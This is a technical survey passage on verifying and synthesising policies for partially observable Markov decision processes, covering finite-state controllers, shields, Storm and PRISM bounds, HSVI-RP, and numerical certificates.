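Consider a Tiger agent that opens a door as soon as it hears the tiger on the same side twice in a row. It needs three memory states: nothing heard yet, last heard left, and last heard right. Suppose the tiger is on the left, and let $s$, $l$ and $r$ be the success probabilities from these memory states. Listening is right with probability 0.85, so

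$$s = 0.85\,l + 0.15\,r, \qquad l = 0.85 + 0.15\,r, \qquad r = 0.85\,l$$

In the second equation, the agent hears "left" again with probability 0.85 and opens the safe door. In the third, it hears "right" again with probability 0.15 and meets the tiger, so this outcome adds nothing to $r$. Substituting the third equation into the second gives $l = 0.85/0.8725 \approx 0.974$, and therefore $r \approx 0.828$ and $s \approx 0.952$. By symmetry, the result is the same with the tiger on the right.

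This agent is right less often than the one that waits for a lead of two, which succeeds with probability 0.970, but it listens 2.4 times on average instead of 2.7. An engineer who doubts the accuracy of 0.85 can solve the equations again with a different value. At an accuracy of 0.65, this agent's success probability falls to 0.738.

The same chain works for other objectives. The probability of staying safe is 1 minus the probability of reaching the hazard. For a parity objective, we find the recurrent classes, check which ones satisfy it, and compute the probability of reaching one of those.

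### Finite controllers are enough for safety

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) states that if some policy stays safe with probability strictly above $\alpha$, then some finite-state controller does too. The controller follows that policy for finitely many steps. If it reaches a belief from which another policy is certain to keep the agent safe, it switches to that one.

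The theorem is true, but this proof relies on a false lemma, which states that a run that never reaches such a belief stays safe with probability zero. The machine with a possible hidden fault is a counterexample, because it can run forever without its operator ever reaching such a belief. The lemma's proof assumes that the chance of an accident within a fixed number of steps stays above some positive constant, but that chance can shrink towards zero as the agent's belief in the faulty state shrinks. Bertrand and colleagues' bet on a winning part of the support repairs the proof, because a controller can place the bet after finitely many steps and needs only finite memory to act on it.

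The theorem gives no bound on how much memory is enough, and no algorithm can compute one in general. If one could, a program could check every controller up to that size and decide whether any policy beats the threshold, but that problem is undecidable.

### Learning a controller from a planner

Planners based on sampling can handle large POMDPs. They simulate possible futures from the current history and return a promising action. Such a planner defines a policy, but only implicitly, one action at a time, so a model checker has nothing to examine. The method of Chakraborty and colleagues, called CPLUS, turns the planner's answers into a finite-state controller:

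1. Take a short list of observation sequences. Ask the planner what it would do after each one, and after each of several continuations.
2. Treat two sequences as the same memory state if the planner's answers agree for every continuation tried so far. Build a controller from these memory states.
3. Use Storm, a program that analyses Markov models, to compute the controller's safety probability. If it is above the threshold, output the controller.
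4. Otherwise, Storm returns a finite list of runs that end in a hazard and have a total probability of at least $1-\alpha$. Compare the controller's actions along these runs with the planner's.
5. If they differ, add the continuation that exposes the difference and return to step 2. If they never differ, report failure.

The grouping of sequences comes from L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning finite automata by asking questions.

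If the planner's policy is good enough, step 4 must find a difference between it and the controller, because a policy that acted like the controller along all the listed runs would also reach a hazard with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The method therefore always finishes if the planner's policy also needs only finite memory. A bad planner can make the search fail but cannot cause a false guarantee, because Storm checks the controller itself.

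In the paper's small example, a robot on a grid of four columns and three rows can see only the colour of its cell. Each move fails with probability 0.1, leaving the robot in place. The robot must avoid the bad cells and stay on the grid with probability above 0.7. The first controller has one memory state and always moves right. Storm returns a run of four successful moves, which takes the robot off the grid and has probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$, more than the permitted 0.3. The second has four memory states and moves right three times, then up and down between two safe cells. The first three moves all succeed with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$, above the required 0.7, so Storm accepts this controller.

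The planner in the experiments, DESPOT, maximises discounted reward, so Chakraborty and colleagues gave it a penalty of 1 for reaching a hazard. With their discount factor of 0.95, a hazard 50 steps away lowers the discounted reward by only 0.077. The planner may therefore give distant hazards too little weight, and the method may fail to find a controller when one exists.

The table compares CPLUS with PAYNT, which searches through small controllers, and with Storm's method of exploring beliefs. CPLUS and PAYNT had 600 seconds per task. The last column gives the success probability of the policy Storm found. For the hallways, CPLUS required the robot to arrive within 100 steps.

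| Task | Threshold | CPLUS | PAYNT | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 grids with holes | 0.5 | failed on all 5 grids | 1 memory state, 0.01 s, on 4 of 5 grids | 0 |
| Short hallway | 0.99 | 25 memory states, 78 s | 5 memory states, 1.4 s | 1.00 |
| Hallway needing 50 steps right | 0.99 | 53 memory states, 139 s | failed | 1.00 |
| Guess which of 5 cards is missing | 0.5 | 118 memory states, 45 s | failed | 0.85 |
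| Guess which of 4 cards is duplicated | 0.5 | 356 memory states, 225 s | failed | 0.56 |
| Guess which of 5 cards is duplicated | 0.5 | failed | failed | 0.51 |
| Rover with limited fuel | 0.5 | 3 memory states, 5 s | 1 memory state, 0.07 s | 0.72 |

The controllers were small enough to check. The largest in the table has 356 memory states and its model has 197 states, which gives at most 70,132 equations. But CPLUS did poorly on the grids with holes. It reached the threshold of 0.5 on 8 of 20 grids of various sizes, while PAYNT reached it on 19 with controllers without memory. Storm explored millions of beliefs on these grids but found no policy with a positive guarantee, because its method does not ensure safety from the beliefs where exploration stops.

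In the reported benchmarks, CPLUS met no threshold that both Storm and PAYNT missed. Its advantage over Storm is often that it produces a smaller result. In a small maze with unreliable moves, Storm explored 17 million beliefs, while CPLUS produced a controller with 14 memory states and PAYNT produced one with a single memory state.

### Searching controllers of a fixed size

PAYNT starts with controllers that have one memory state and gradually allows more. A deterministic controller with $N$ memory states must choose an action and a next memory state for each combination of memory state and observation. With $Z$ observations and $A$ actions, there are

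$$(A N)^{N Z}$$

such controllers. For three observations and four actions, that is 64 controllers with one memory state, 262,144 with two, about five billion with three and more than $10^{19}$ with five.

A search can discard many controllers at once. Suppose it has fixed some of a controller's choices and left the rest open. An agent that could see the true state and make the open choices separately in each state would do at least as well as any controller that completes the fixed choices. Solving an ordinary MDP gives the best value this agent could achieve. If that value is below the threshold, no completion can reach it, so the search can discard them all.

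*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) builds this test into a logical solver. Its running example is a beetle on a tiny grid that must move in the same direction on all tiles of the same colour. The solver might first assign north to yellow tiles, south to red and west to blue. Storm then computes the best value with the green tiles left open. If that value is too low, the solver rules out that combination of three choices. The user can add other logical conditions, such as requiring different directions on blue and yellow tiles. The method can also look for one policy that works in each of several environments.

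A search of this kind can prove that no controller in its finite set meets the threshold, but not that larger controllers fail. Suppose a blind robot must take exactly 50 steps right and then one step down, and a step down at any other point is fatal. A deterministic controller with 50 or fewer memory states always fails. Without observations, its memory soon starts to repeat, so it either steps down too early or never does. With 51 memory states, the robot can count to 50 and succeed with certainty. Someone who tried deterministic controllers of every size up to 50 would see no improvement. Randomisation helps only a little here. The best randomised controller with one memory state steps down with probability 1/51 each time and succeeds with probability 0.007.

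Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues combined PAYNT with Storm's belief exploration in 2023. Storm has to stop exploring somewhere, and PAYNT's controllers provide success probabilities for the beliefs where it stops. PAYNT uses Storm's policies to choose which actions to try first and to identify where more memory might help. The combination can find better controllers sooner, but if the search fails, a larger controller might still succeed.

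### A lower bound on the cost of limited memory

One can sometimes prove, without searching through them, that all controllers of a given size fall short. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, do this for discounted rewards by finding situations that need different actions but that the agent cannot tell apart from its current observation. If its memory cannot distinguish them either, the agent must sometimes choose wrongly.

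Their main example is a tracking task. An object moves at random around a ring of $K$ positions, and the agent guesses its position at every step, earning 1 for each correct guess. With probability $q$ the sensor reports the exact position, and otherwise it reports only how far the object has just moved. The first report is always exact. An agent with unlimited memory can add up the movements and is always right. For a controller with $B$ bits of memory, which means $2^B$ memory states, the smallest possible loss is

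$$\frac{\gamma(1-q)}{1-\gamma}\left(1 - \frac{2^B}{K}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $2^B$ divides $K$.

With 16 positions, two bits of memory, $q = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula gives a loss of $7.2 \cdot 0.75 = 5.4$. An agent with unlimited memory earns a total of 10, so the best two-bit controller earns 4.6. When the sensor reports only a movement, all 16 positions are equally likely and the four memory states allow at most four different guesses, so the guess is right at most a quarter of the time. A controller can reach this limit by remembering the remainder when the position is divided by four, which it can update exactly after each movement. With four bits, it can remember the position itself, and the loss is zero.

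The counting argument behind the discounted-reward formula also limits the probability of success. At each step after the first, any two-bit controller guesses correctly with probability at most $0.2 + 0.8 \cdot 0.25 = 0.4$.

For general models, the paper replaces the counting with Fano's inequality from information theory. If there are $N$ equally likely situations that the observation does not distinguish, the agent lacks $\log_2 N$ bits of information, and its memory supplies at most $B$ of them. Its probability of error is then at least

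$$\frac{\log_2 N - B - 1}{\log_2 N}$$

The lower bound on the loss is the product of this probability, the chance of being in such a situation, and the smallest loss from a wrong action, discounted for time. The bound applies widely but can be weak. In the tracking task, it gives an error probability of only 1/4 instead of 3/4, and so a loss of 1.8 instead of 5.4.

Kutay and colleagues also built small controllers and simulated them on eleven benchmarks. In a shuttle task, eight memory states were enough to match the average reward of a planner that used the full belief. On one grid task, a controller with 16 memory states earned 0.60, compared with the planner's 2.08. The paper also proves a limit on how far its controllers fall short of the optimum, but with the regularisation used in the experiments, the theorem applies only to discount factors below about 0.01.

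### Checking recurrent neural networks

A recurrent neural network updates a vector of numbers, its hidden state, with each new observation. The vector can take too many values for a model checker to list. In *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021), Carr, Jansen and Topcu extract a finite-state controller from the network. They train a second network to compress the hidden state into one of a small number of codes. Each code becomes a memory state of the controller, and the networks' behaviour determines the controller's actions and its moves between codes. A model checker then analyses the controller together with the POMDP.

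Chakraborty and colleagues say that methods of this kind give no formal guarantees, while Junges and colleagues describe work on recurrent policies as verification. Both descriptions are defensible. The compression is not guaranteed to produce a good controller or one that behaves like the network, but the success probability computed for the resulting controller is exact in the model.

A guarantee proved for the extracted controller does not automatically apply to the original network. An engineer who deploys the network must also show how often the two would act differently. Suppose that, under the controller, the probability of ever reaching a history at which the network would choose another action is at most $\delta$. The network's success probability is then at most $\delta$ lower than the controller's, because the two behave identically on all other runs. If the controller succeeds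 with probability 0.99 and $\delta$ is 0.02, the network succeeds with probability at least 0.97.

### Shielding an unverified agent

A shield is a program that blocks dangerous actions while an agent runs. It tracks the belief support and allows an action only if every support that could result is winning. The agent may be a neural network, an online planner or anything else. If it starts in a winning support, it never reaches a hazard in the model, whichever allowed actions it chooses.

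In the two-cell task, the shield alone does not ensure that the agent reaches the goal. While the agent does not know its cell, the shield allows only scanning. Once the agent knows that it is in cell A, the shield allows it to move right or scan again, so it could scan forever. Junges and colleagues prove that the agent reaches the goal with probability one if it is fair, meaning that whenever a support recurs infinitely often, the agent also takes each allowed action there infinitely often. An agent that gives every allowed action some fixed positive probability is fair. The shield keeps the agent away from hazards even if the agent is not fair.

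The shield needs to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) examine what happens if the model's set of possible transitions is wrong. For avoiding hazards, the model may include transitions that cannot happen, which only makes the shield more cautious, but it must not omit a real one, such as a slip that could take a robot into a hole. (The paper's sentence introducing this theorem states the condition backwards, but the formal definition is correct.) For reaching a goal, extra transitions are harmful too, because the agent might wait forever for one that cannot happen.

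Carr and colleagues tested shields on agents that learn by trial and error. The table shows how many of 5,000 episodes included a violation when the agent used REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, averaged over six grid tasks. In the last two rows, the agent learned with a shield for 1,000 episodes before the researchers removed it.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
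|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem as long as the model is right. The low numbers in the last row are only experimental results, since nothing constrains the agent once the shield is removed. Shields also helped the agents learn, because an episode that does not end in a crash is more likely to reach the goal. In a maze with traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, and reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. But in a task where the agent had to evade a faster robot, an agent acting at random with a shield reached the goal in only 8 per cent of episodes. The agent is guaranteed to reach the goal eventually, but that may not happen within an episode of limited length.

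Shields can also constrain a planner that chooses its actions online. In the experiments of *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, an unshielded planner visited unsafe states between 0.5 and 192.1 times on average, depending on the task. With a shield, it visited none in every case where the program could compute the shield. Shielding sometimes greatly reduced the reward. On the largest model, which had 1.2 million states, the average return fell from 1,008 to 540 when the shield also restricted the planner's simulations of later actions, and to −119 when it restricted only the next action.

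This planner represents its belief as a collection of sampled states, called particles, and the shield checks only those. If a possible state is missing from the collection, the shield may allow an action that is dangerous in that state. A state with a probability of one in ten thousand is missing from 10,000 independent samples 37 per cent of the time. According to the paper, safety therefore depends on having enough particles. An exact record of the belief support, the set of all states the belief considers possible, would remove the problem.

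### Shields for larger models

The number of supports limits how large a model can be if a program is to compute a shield for it. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the world into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each. Every part also includes the states just across its border, so that its shield can prevent a step into a hazard there. While the agent runs, each shield checks actions against the possible states in its own part, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields allow.

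| Task | States in full model | Single shield | Composed shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Maze with traps, 20 × 20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Rover with limited fuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | timed out | 860 s |
| Intercept a robot, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

According to the abstract, the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than other approaches can. Where the paper gives the size of the full model, the largest model with a composed shield is 1.6 to 5 times as large as the largest with a single shield. The method also produced a shield for one pursuit task whose full model was too large to build.

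The paper proves that composed shields avoid hazards. Reaching the goal is harder, because the union of two winning supports may not be winning, as in the task where the scanner sometimes reports the wrong cell. Suppose that cells A and B in that task belong to different parts. The shield for A's part allows moving right and scanning, and the shield for B's part allows moving left and scanning. Together they allow only scanning, which never establishes for certain which cell the agent is in. The agent stays safe but never reaches the goal, although the shield for either part would be enough if the agent knew it was in that part.

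### Shields for unreliable sensors

If a camera can confuse any two states, almost every state may remain in the support. A shield based on supports then blocks nearly every action, however rare the errors are. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use probabilities instead. They assume that the system's movements are known exactly and use labelled data to estimate a range for each of the sensor's error rates. Their shield tracks a set of beliefs that contains every belief consistent with these ranges. It allows an action only if that action is acceptable with at least a required probability under every belief in the set.

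The worked example has two states, and the agent's belief in the first is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent then receives an observation that has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in the first state and between 0.2 and 0.4 in the second. The new belief in the first state is lowest when the old belief is 0.4 and the observation probabilities are 0.7 in the first state and 0.4 in the second. Bayes' rule then gives the first state a weight of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and the second a weight of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the new belief is 0.28/0.52, or about 0.538. The most favourable values give about 0.871. If an action is safe only in the first state, the shield allows it when the required probability of safety is 0.5 and blocks it when the requirement is 0.6.

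This guarantee is weaker than that of a shield based on supports. It holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, and only for a limited number of steps. Even then, each allowed action may carry a small risk, and a risk of 0.01 per step can add up to as much as 0.5 over 50 steps. In tests on four tasks, including an aircraft taxiing by camera, the shield and its variants improved safety over earlier methods. The version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A faster version, which samples possible beliefs instead of enclosing all of them, could handle larger models but has no proof of soundness.

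## Computed bounds on the best achievable probability

No algorithm can approximate every reachability value, but programs can often prove lower and upper bounds. The lower bound comes from a policy. The upper bound comes from an easier problem, in which the agent receives information it would not really have. PRISM and Storm, the two main model checkers for probabilistic systems, compute both kinds of bound. They start from the belief MDP, a fully observed model whose states are the agent's beliefs. It usually has infinitely many states, so they replace it with a finite model that standard algorithms can solve. The same methods work for LTL tasks that a finite run can complete, once the model includes an automaton that tracks the task.

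### Exploring some beliefs and cutting off the rest

*Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) describes how Storm computes lower bounds. Its small example amounts to a hidden switch that starts in the off position. Each time the agent waits, the switch turns on with probability one half, and once on, it stays on. The agent can press a button once, and succeeds only if the switch is on. Waiting $n$ times before pressing succeeds with probability $1 - (1/2)^n$, so the value is one, but there are infinitely many beliefs to explore.

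Suppose the program stops exploring at the belief after two waits, when the switch is on with probability 3/4. It needs a number for this belief that is no greater than the belief's true value. Any fixed policy $\sigma$ provides one. If $\sigma$ succeeds with probability $U^{\sigma}(q)$ from state $q$, the program can use

$$\sum_q b(q)\, U^{\sigma}(q)$$

The bound for the whole task then depends on the choice of $\sigma$.

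| How the program values the belief after two waits | Lower bound on the value |
|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | 0.500 |
| Press at once | 0.750 |
| At each step, press with probability 0.1 and otherwise wait | 0.955 |

The policy in the last row needs no memory. It succeeds with probability 1 if the switch is already on and 0.818 if it is off, for a weighted average of 0.955. Storm uses a heuristic to choose a memoryless policy, based on the actions that would be best if the agent could see the state. In the experiments, the resulting lower bounds were mostly within 10 per cent of the upper bounds.

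Bork and colleagues also tried belief clipping, which replaces a belief $b$ with a more convenient belief $c$ that the program explores anyway. The program finds the largest multiple of $c$ that fits under $b$. If $b$ gives two states probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and $c$ gives them 0.25 and 0.75, that multiple is $0.7/0.75 = 0.933$. An agent at $b$ can follow the best plan for $c$, so

$$\mathrm{val}(b) \geq 0.933 \cdot \mathrm{val}(c)$$

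The remaining 0.067 counts as failure, unless the agent would reach the target from those states whatever it did. An optimisation program finds the $c$ that loses the least probability. But the losses compound, and ten clips of this size in a row would leave half the original probability. Bork and colleagues found that clipping generally did not improve on simple cut-offs. On a task in which a robot must reach a target with limited fuel, cut-offs alone gave a lower bound of 0.67 in under a second. Adding clipping took 92 seconds at one setting and gave the same bound.

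### Letting the agent see the state

An agent that can see the state does at least as well as one that cannot, because it can ignore what it sees. If $\mathrm{val}_{\mathrm{MDP}}(q)$ is the best success probability of a fully informed agent that starts in state $q$, then

$$\mathrm{val}(b) \leq \sum_q b(q)\, \mathrm{val}_{\mathrm{MDP}}(q)$$

The right-hand side is easy to compute but can be far too high. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors with equal probability, and the agent has no sensor and may open only one door. A fully informed agent always opens the correct door, so the bound is $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 1 = 1$, while the true value is 0.5.

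Exploring one step fixes this, because each door then leads to success or failure with probability one half and nothing remains to cut off. But exploring further does not always improve the bound. Suppose the prize is behind the left door with probability 0.6, and the agent may also wait, but during each wait the prize changes doors with probability 0.1. As the agent waits, the probability that the prize is on the left falls from 0.6 to 0.58, then 0.564, and continues towards one half without ever repeating. Waiting only makes the agent less certain, so the best achievable probability is 0.6. A program that explores a thousand waits and then applies the full-observability bound still returns 1, because the bound assumes that the agent can see the prize after the last wait.

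*Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (Norman, Parker and Zou, 2015) analyses a similar benchmark, a protocol for transferring information so that neither party can later deny taking part. The sender secretly picks a number between 1 and $K$, and a dishonest recipient gains an unfair advantage by stopping at the right moment. With full observability, the recipient can always cheat successfully. Without it, the recipient's best achievable probability of cheating successfully is $1/K$. Because the policy here belongs to an attacker, the security guarantee is the upper bound, which covers every strategy the attacker might use.

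### Rounding beliefs to a grid

PRISM obtains upper bounds by giving the agent a smaller amount of free information. It chooses a finite grid of beliefs and writes every other belief as a mixture of nearby grid points. In the example with the moving prize, let the grid contain all multiples of 0.1. The belief 0.58 is then a mixture of 0.6, with weight 0.8, and 0.5, with weight 0.2. The program pretends that someone tells the agent which of the two is correct. The agent could ignore this, so its value cannot fall:

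$$\mathrm{val}(0.58) \leq 0.8 \cdot \mathrm{val}(0.6) + 0.2 \cdot \mathrm{val}(0.5)$$

Waiting at 0.6 now leads back to 0.6 or to 0.5, so the model is finite. Its best success probability is 0.6, which is the true value.

A finer grid can give a worse bound. In the version with no waiting and equal probabilities, a grid of resolution 2 contains the belief one half and gives the correct bound of 0.5. A grid of resolution 3 contains only 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the calculation treats the agent as if it knew, without observing anything, that one door has probability 2/3, and the bound rises to 0.667. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) reports a similar outlier, in which PRISM did unusually well at resolution 3 on a small navigation task. Higher resolutions generally gave better bounds, but above 11 PRISM ran out of time or memory.

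If $n$ states produce the same observation, a grid of resolution $M$ has $\binom{M+n-1}{n-1}$ points for that observation. Nine states and a resolution of eight give 12,870 points. Norman and colleagues' results on the protocol show the effect.

| Largest secret number $K$ | Grid resolution | Grid points in total | Bounds | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5,734 | 0.250 to 0.281 | 0.8 |
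| 4 | 24 | 79,278 | 0.250 to 0.250 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 4 | 23,435 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 318,312 | 0.125 to 0.237 | 304.6 |

PRISM computes the lower bounds by extracting a policy from the solved grid model and checking it as a Markov chain. These bounds were exact from the start, so the gap between the lower and upper bounds came entirely from the grid approximation.

In *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020) made the method faster in Storm. Their program builds only the grid points it needs, uses a different resolution for each observation, and applies the full-observability bound where it stops exploring. It then refines the grid where the rounding was coarsest. For the protocol with $K = 8$, the belief MDP was finite, and exploring all of it gave the exact answer in under a second.

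As Fijalkow and colleagues state, the bounds from PRISM and Storm are sound, but they are not guaranteed to converge to the value in general. Norman and colleagues write that "asymptotic convergence of the grid based approach is guaranteed", but this cannot be true of every reachability problem. If it were, a program could combine the grid bounds with the lower bounds from longer and longer plans to approximate every reachability value, which no program can do.

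### Heuristic search without discounting

Planners for discounted rewards have long used a more selective method, heuristic search value iteration. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value at every belief and explores where the difference between them matters most. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Ho, Feather and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to reachability as HSVI-RP.

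The convergence proof for the original method relies on discounting in two ways. The first is to limit the length of a trial, which is a single simulated path through the beliefs. The method ends a trial at depth $t$ when the gap is at most $\varepsilon \gamma^{-t}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this tolerance exceeds 1 after 90 steps, so every trial ends by then if the values lie between 0 and 1. Without discounting, the tolerance stays at 0.01, and a trial can loop forever.

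The other concerns the updates. Suppose the agent facing two doors may wait and the prize does not move. The value $v$ satisfies

$$v = \max(0.5,\; v)$$

Every number from 0.5 to 1 solves this equation, and the true value is the smallest solution. An upper bound that starts at 1 therefore stays at 1, however often the program updates it. With a discount factor of 0.95, the equation becomes $v = \max(0.5,\, 0.95v)$. Its only solution is 0.5, which an upper bound starting at 1 reaches in 14 updates.

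Using a discount factor close to one is not a safe substitute for computing the undiscounted probability. Ho and colleagues ran SARSOP, a planner for discounted rewards, on a 20 × 20 grid where the best probability of reaching the target is about 0.782. With a discount factor of 0.95, its bounds were 0.028 and 0.049, so even the upper bound was far below the true probability. With 0.99999, the bounds were 0.781 and 0.782. But on the small fuel task, where the true value is 0.672, the same discount factor gave bounds of 0.20 and 0.98.

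HSVI-RP works as follows:

1. Start with a lower bound from very simple plans, which ignore observations and repeat one action, and with the full-observability upper bound.
2. Run a trial from the initial belief. At each step, choose an action whose upper bound is close to the highest, with a bonus for actions that earlier trials seldom chose. Then follow an observation that is likely, leads to a belief with a large gap, or has had few visits.
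3. End the trial when the gap is small enough or the path reaches a maximum depth, which increases when progress stalls. If two paths lead to the same belief, store it only once, and avoid repeating loops.
4. Go back along the path and update both bounds at each belief.
5. After every ten trials, recompute the upper bounds for all explored beliefs together. Keep the upper bounds at the edge of the explored region, reset all the others to their lower bounds, and update repeatedly until the numbers stop rising.

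The last step solves the problem with waiting. Starting from below, the updates rise to 0.5 and stop there, at the smallest solution.

Improving the bounds at one belief can also tighten them at others. The program stores each plan's success probability from every state, and averaging these over any belief gives a lower bound there. For upper bounds, it uses the same mixing argument as the grid method, but with beliefs the search has visited. Ho and colleagues prove that the lower bound converges to the value if some optimal policy needs only finite memory. The theorem does not cover the Tiger problem because that problem has no optimal policy. There is no such theorem for the upper bound, and Ho and colleagues note that it does not converge in some models.

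### Benchmarks as of 2024

Ho and colleagues compared the programs on one core of a desktop computer, with two hours per task. They report the best result from several settings of PRISM and Storm. Storm's lower and upper bounds come from separate runs, and the table gives the time for each.

| Task | PRISM | Storm, lower | Storm, upper | HSVI-RP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol with $K = 8$ | 0.125 to 0.189, 58 s | 0.125, under 1 s | 0.125, under 1 s | 0.125 to 0.125, under 1 s |
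| Anonymous payment among 4 diners | 0.33 to 0.77, 33 s | 0.33, under 1 s | 0.33, under 1 s | 0.33 to 0.33, 15.6 s |
| Collect a good rock and leave | failed | 0.63, 1,223 s | 0.75, under 1 s | 0.75 to 0.75, 2.8 s |
| Cross a 4 × 4 grid | 0.21 to 1.0, under 1 s | 0.928, 118 s | 0.984, 6.3 s | 0.928 to 0.928, under 1 s |
| Limited fuel, 6 × 6 grid | 0.67 to 0.72, 136 s | 0.672, 1.4 s | 0.687, under 1 s | 0.672 to 0.672, 1.4 s |
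| Limited fuel, 20 × 20 grid | failed | 0.144, 142 s | 0.999, 7.6 s | 0.328 to 0.999, 1,356 s |

HSVI-RP closed the gap between its lower and upper bounds on most tasks and explored far fewer beliefs than Storm. On the 4 × 4 grid it needed 194 beliefs, while Storm used 10 million for its lower bound. Storm was faster when the belief MDP was small enough to explore completely. On the largest fuel task, HSVI-RP had the best lower bound, but its upper bound was useless.

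HSVI-RP also did less well when a drone had to avoid a moving obstacle that it could see only from nearby. With a viewing distance of one cell, HSVI-RP's lower and upper bounds after two hours were 0.884 and 0.957. The combination of Storm and PAYNT described earlier reached a lower bound of 0.890 in 427 seconds, and Storm alone found an upper bound of 0.942. Since each bound is valid on its own, the best achievable probability lies between 0.890 and 0.942.

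The 2026 comparison by Chakraborty and colleagues omits HSVI-RP and gives only lower bounds for Storm, so it doesn't update the earlier comparison of gaps between upper and lower bounds. It does show how quickly belief exploration grows. In a task of guessing which card in a deck was duplicated, Storm's belief model grew from 40 beliefs with two kinds of card to 19,603 with five, roughly eightfold for each kind added.

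### Reading the two numbers

The drone results show how an upper bound can prove that a requirement is unattainable. Suppose the drone must reach the target with probability at least 0.95. With a viewing distance of one cell, the upper bound is 0.942, so no controller can meet the requirement, however much memory or computing power it has. With a viewing distance of two cells, the same combination of Storm and PAYNT found a lower bound of 0.971, so some controller can meet it. The engineer therefore needs a better sensor, and further work on the software for the old one would not help, unless the model itself changes. For example, a different set of actions or a slower obstacle could also make the requirement attainable.

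A lower bound of 0.971 applies to the policy used to compute it, not necessarily to the one installed on the drone, so an engineer who wants that guarantee has to extract the policy and run it. For Storm's cut-offs, this policy follows the explored beliefs until it reaches a cut-off and then switches to the simple policy. It is a finite-state controller, but it may need a memory state for each explored belief, and there can be millions of them.

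Extraction can also go wrong. In the task with two doors and free waiting, "open the left door" and "wait once, then open the left door" both succeed with probability 0.5. An agent that chooses a new plan at every step could pick the second one each time and never open a door. It must either carry out the whole plan or follow a rule that prevents such loops. Checking the finished controller as a Markov chain would reveal the mistake.

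A wide gap is harder to interpret. On the 8 × 8 fuel task, the lower bound has been about 0.45 since 2020, while the best upper bound fell from 0.58 in Bork and colleagues' 2020 paper to 0.51 in their 2022 paper, and then to 0.446 with HSVI-RP. The early gap came entirely from weak upper bounds. But in the Condon–Lipton worlds described earlier, any sound program leaves some gaps open, however long it runs. The output can look the same in both cases. On the 20 × 20 fuel task, the bounds are 0.328 and 0.999, and we cannot tell from them whether a good controller is still undiscovered or the upper bound is too high.

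Some checks can help identify why a gap remains between the bounds. If the belief MDP is finite, exploring all of it gives the exact value. If the model is revealing or posterior-deterministic, some algorithm can close the gap, although it may take far too long. An engineer can also run another program. If it finds a tighter upper or lower bound, the first search caused at least part of the gap.

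### Numerical errors and certificates

The proofs behind these bounds assume that the program solves its finite model correctly. Many programs use value iteration, which starts with a guess for each state and repeatedly replaces it with the best average over the next states. The simplest version starts from zero and stops when the numbers hardly change, which can be much too early. Suppose an agent reaches its goal with probability one in ten million at each step and can keep trying forever, so its success probability is one. A program that stops when an update changes the result by less than one part in a million would return about 0.09, after some 950,000 updates.

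The value 0.09 is a correct but useless lower bound and an incorrect upper bound. HSVI-RP computes its upper bounds by updating from below, and the proof that they are sound assumes that the updates have converged. A version that stops too early could therefore report an upper bound below the true value.

*Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists three established variants with better stopping rules: interval, sound and optimistic value iteration. Interval value iteration approaches the answer from above and below, and treats loops separately so that the upper estimates can fall. Storm computed the 2020 upper bounds with optimistic value iteration and the 2022 lower bounds with sound value iteration, both with a relative precision of one in a million.

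Even a precise answer may not be a bound. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that in its experiments the model checker Storm returns a single number within a given precision of the exact result, not a lower and an upper bound. If that number is 0.9000003, the exact result may be as low as 0.8999994, so the number does not prove that the probability is at least a required 0.9.

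Rounding is a separate source of error. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so adding $10^{-17}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. Such errors are normally tiny, but they can turn a loop that the agent leaves with probability $10^{-17}$ into one that it never leaves. Exact fractions avoid the problem but are slow. A faster remedy is to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step.

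A certificate makes it possible to use fast, inexact arithmetic for the search and exact arithmetic only for the final check. For an upper bound, the certificate assigns a non-negative number $u(b)$ to each state $b$ of the finite model, with $u = 1$ at the goal. The checker confirms that for every state $b$ other than the goal and every action $a$,

$$u(b) \geq \sum_{b'} P(b' \mid b, a)\, u(b')$$

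Whatever the agent does, the average of $u$ then never rises. Since $u$ is 1 at the goal, the probability of reaching the goal is at most the value of $u$ at the start. In the task with two doors and free waiting, 0.5 passes this check, and so does 1, which is a valid but weak bound. A value of 0.49 fails because opening a door succeeds with probability 0.5. The check is valid even if the program's updates have not converged.

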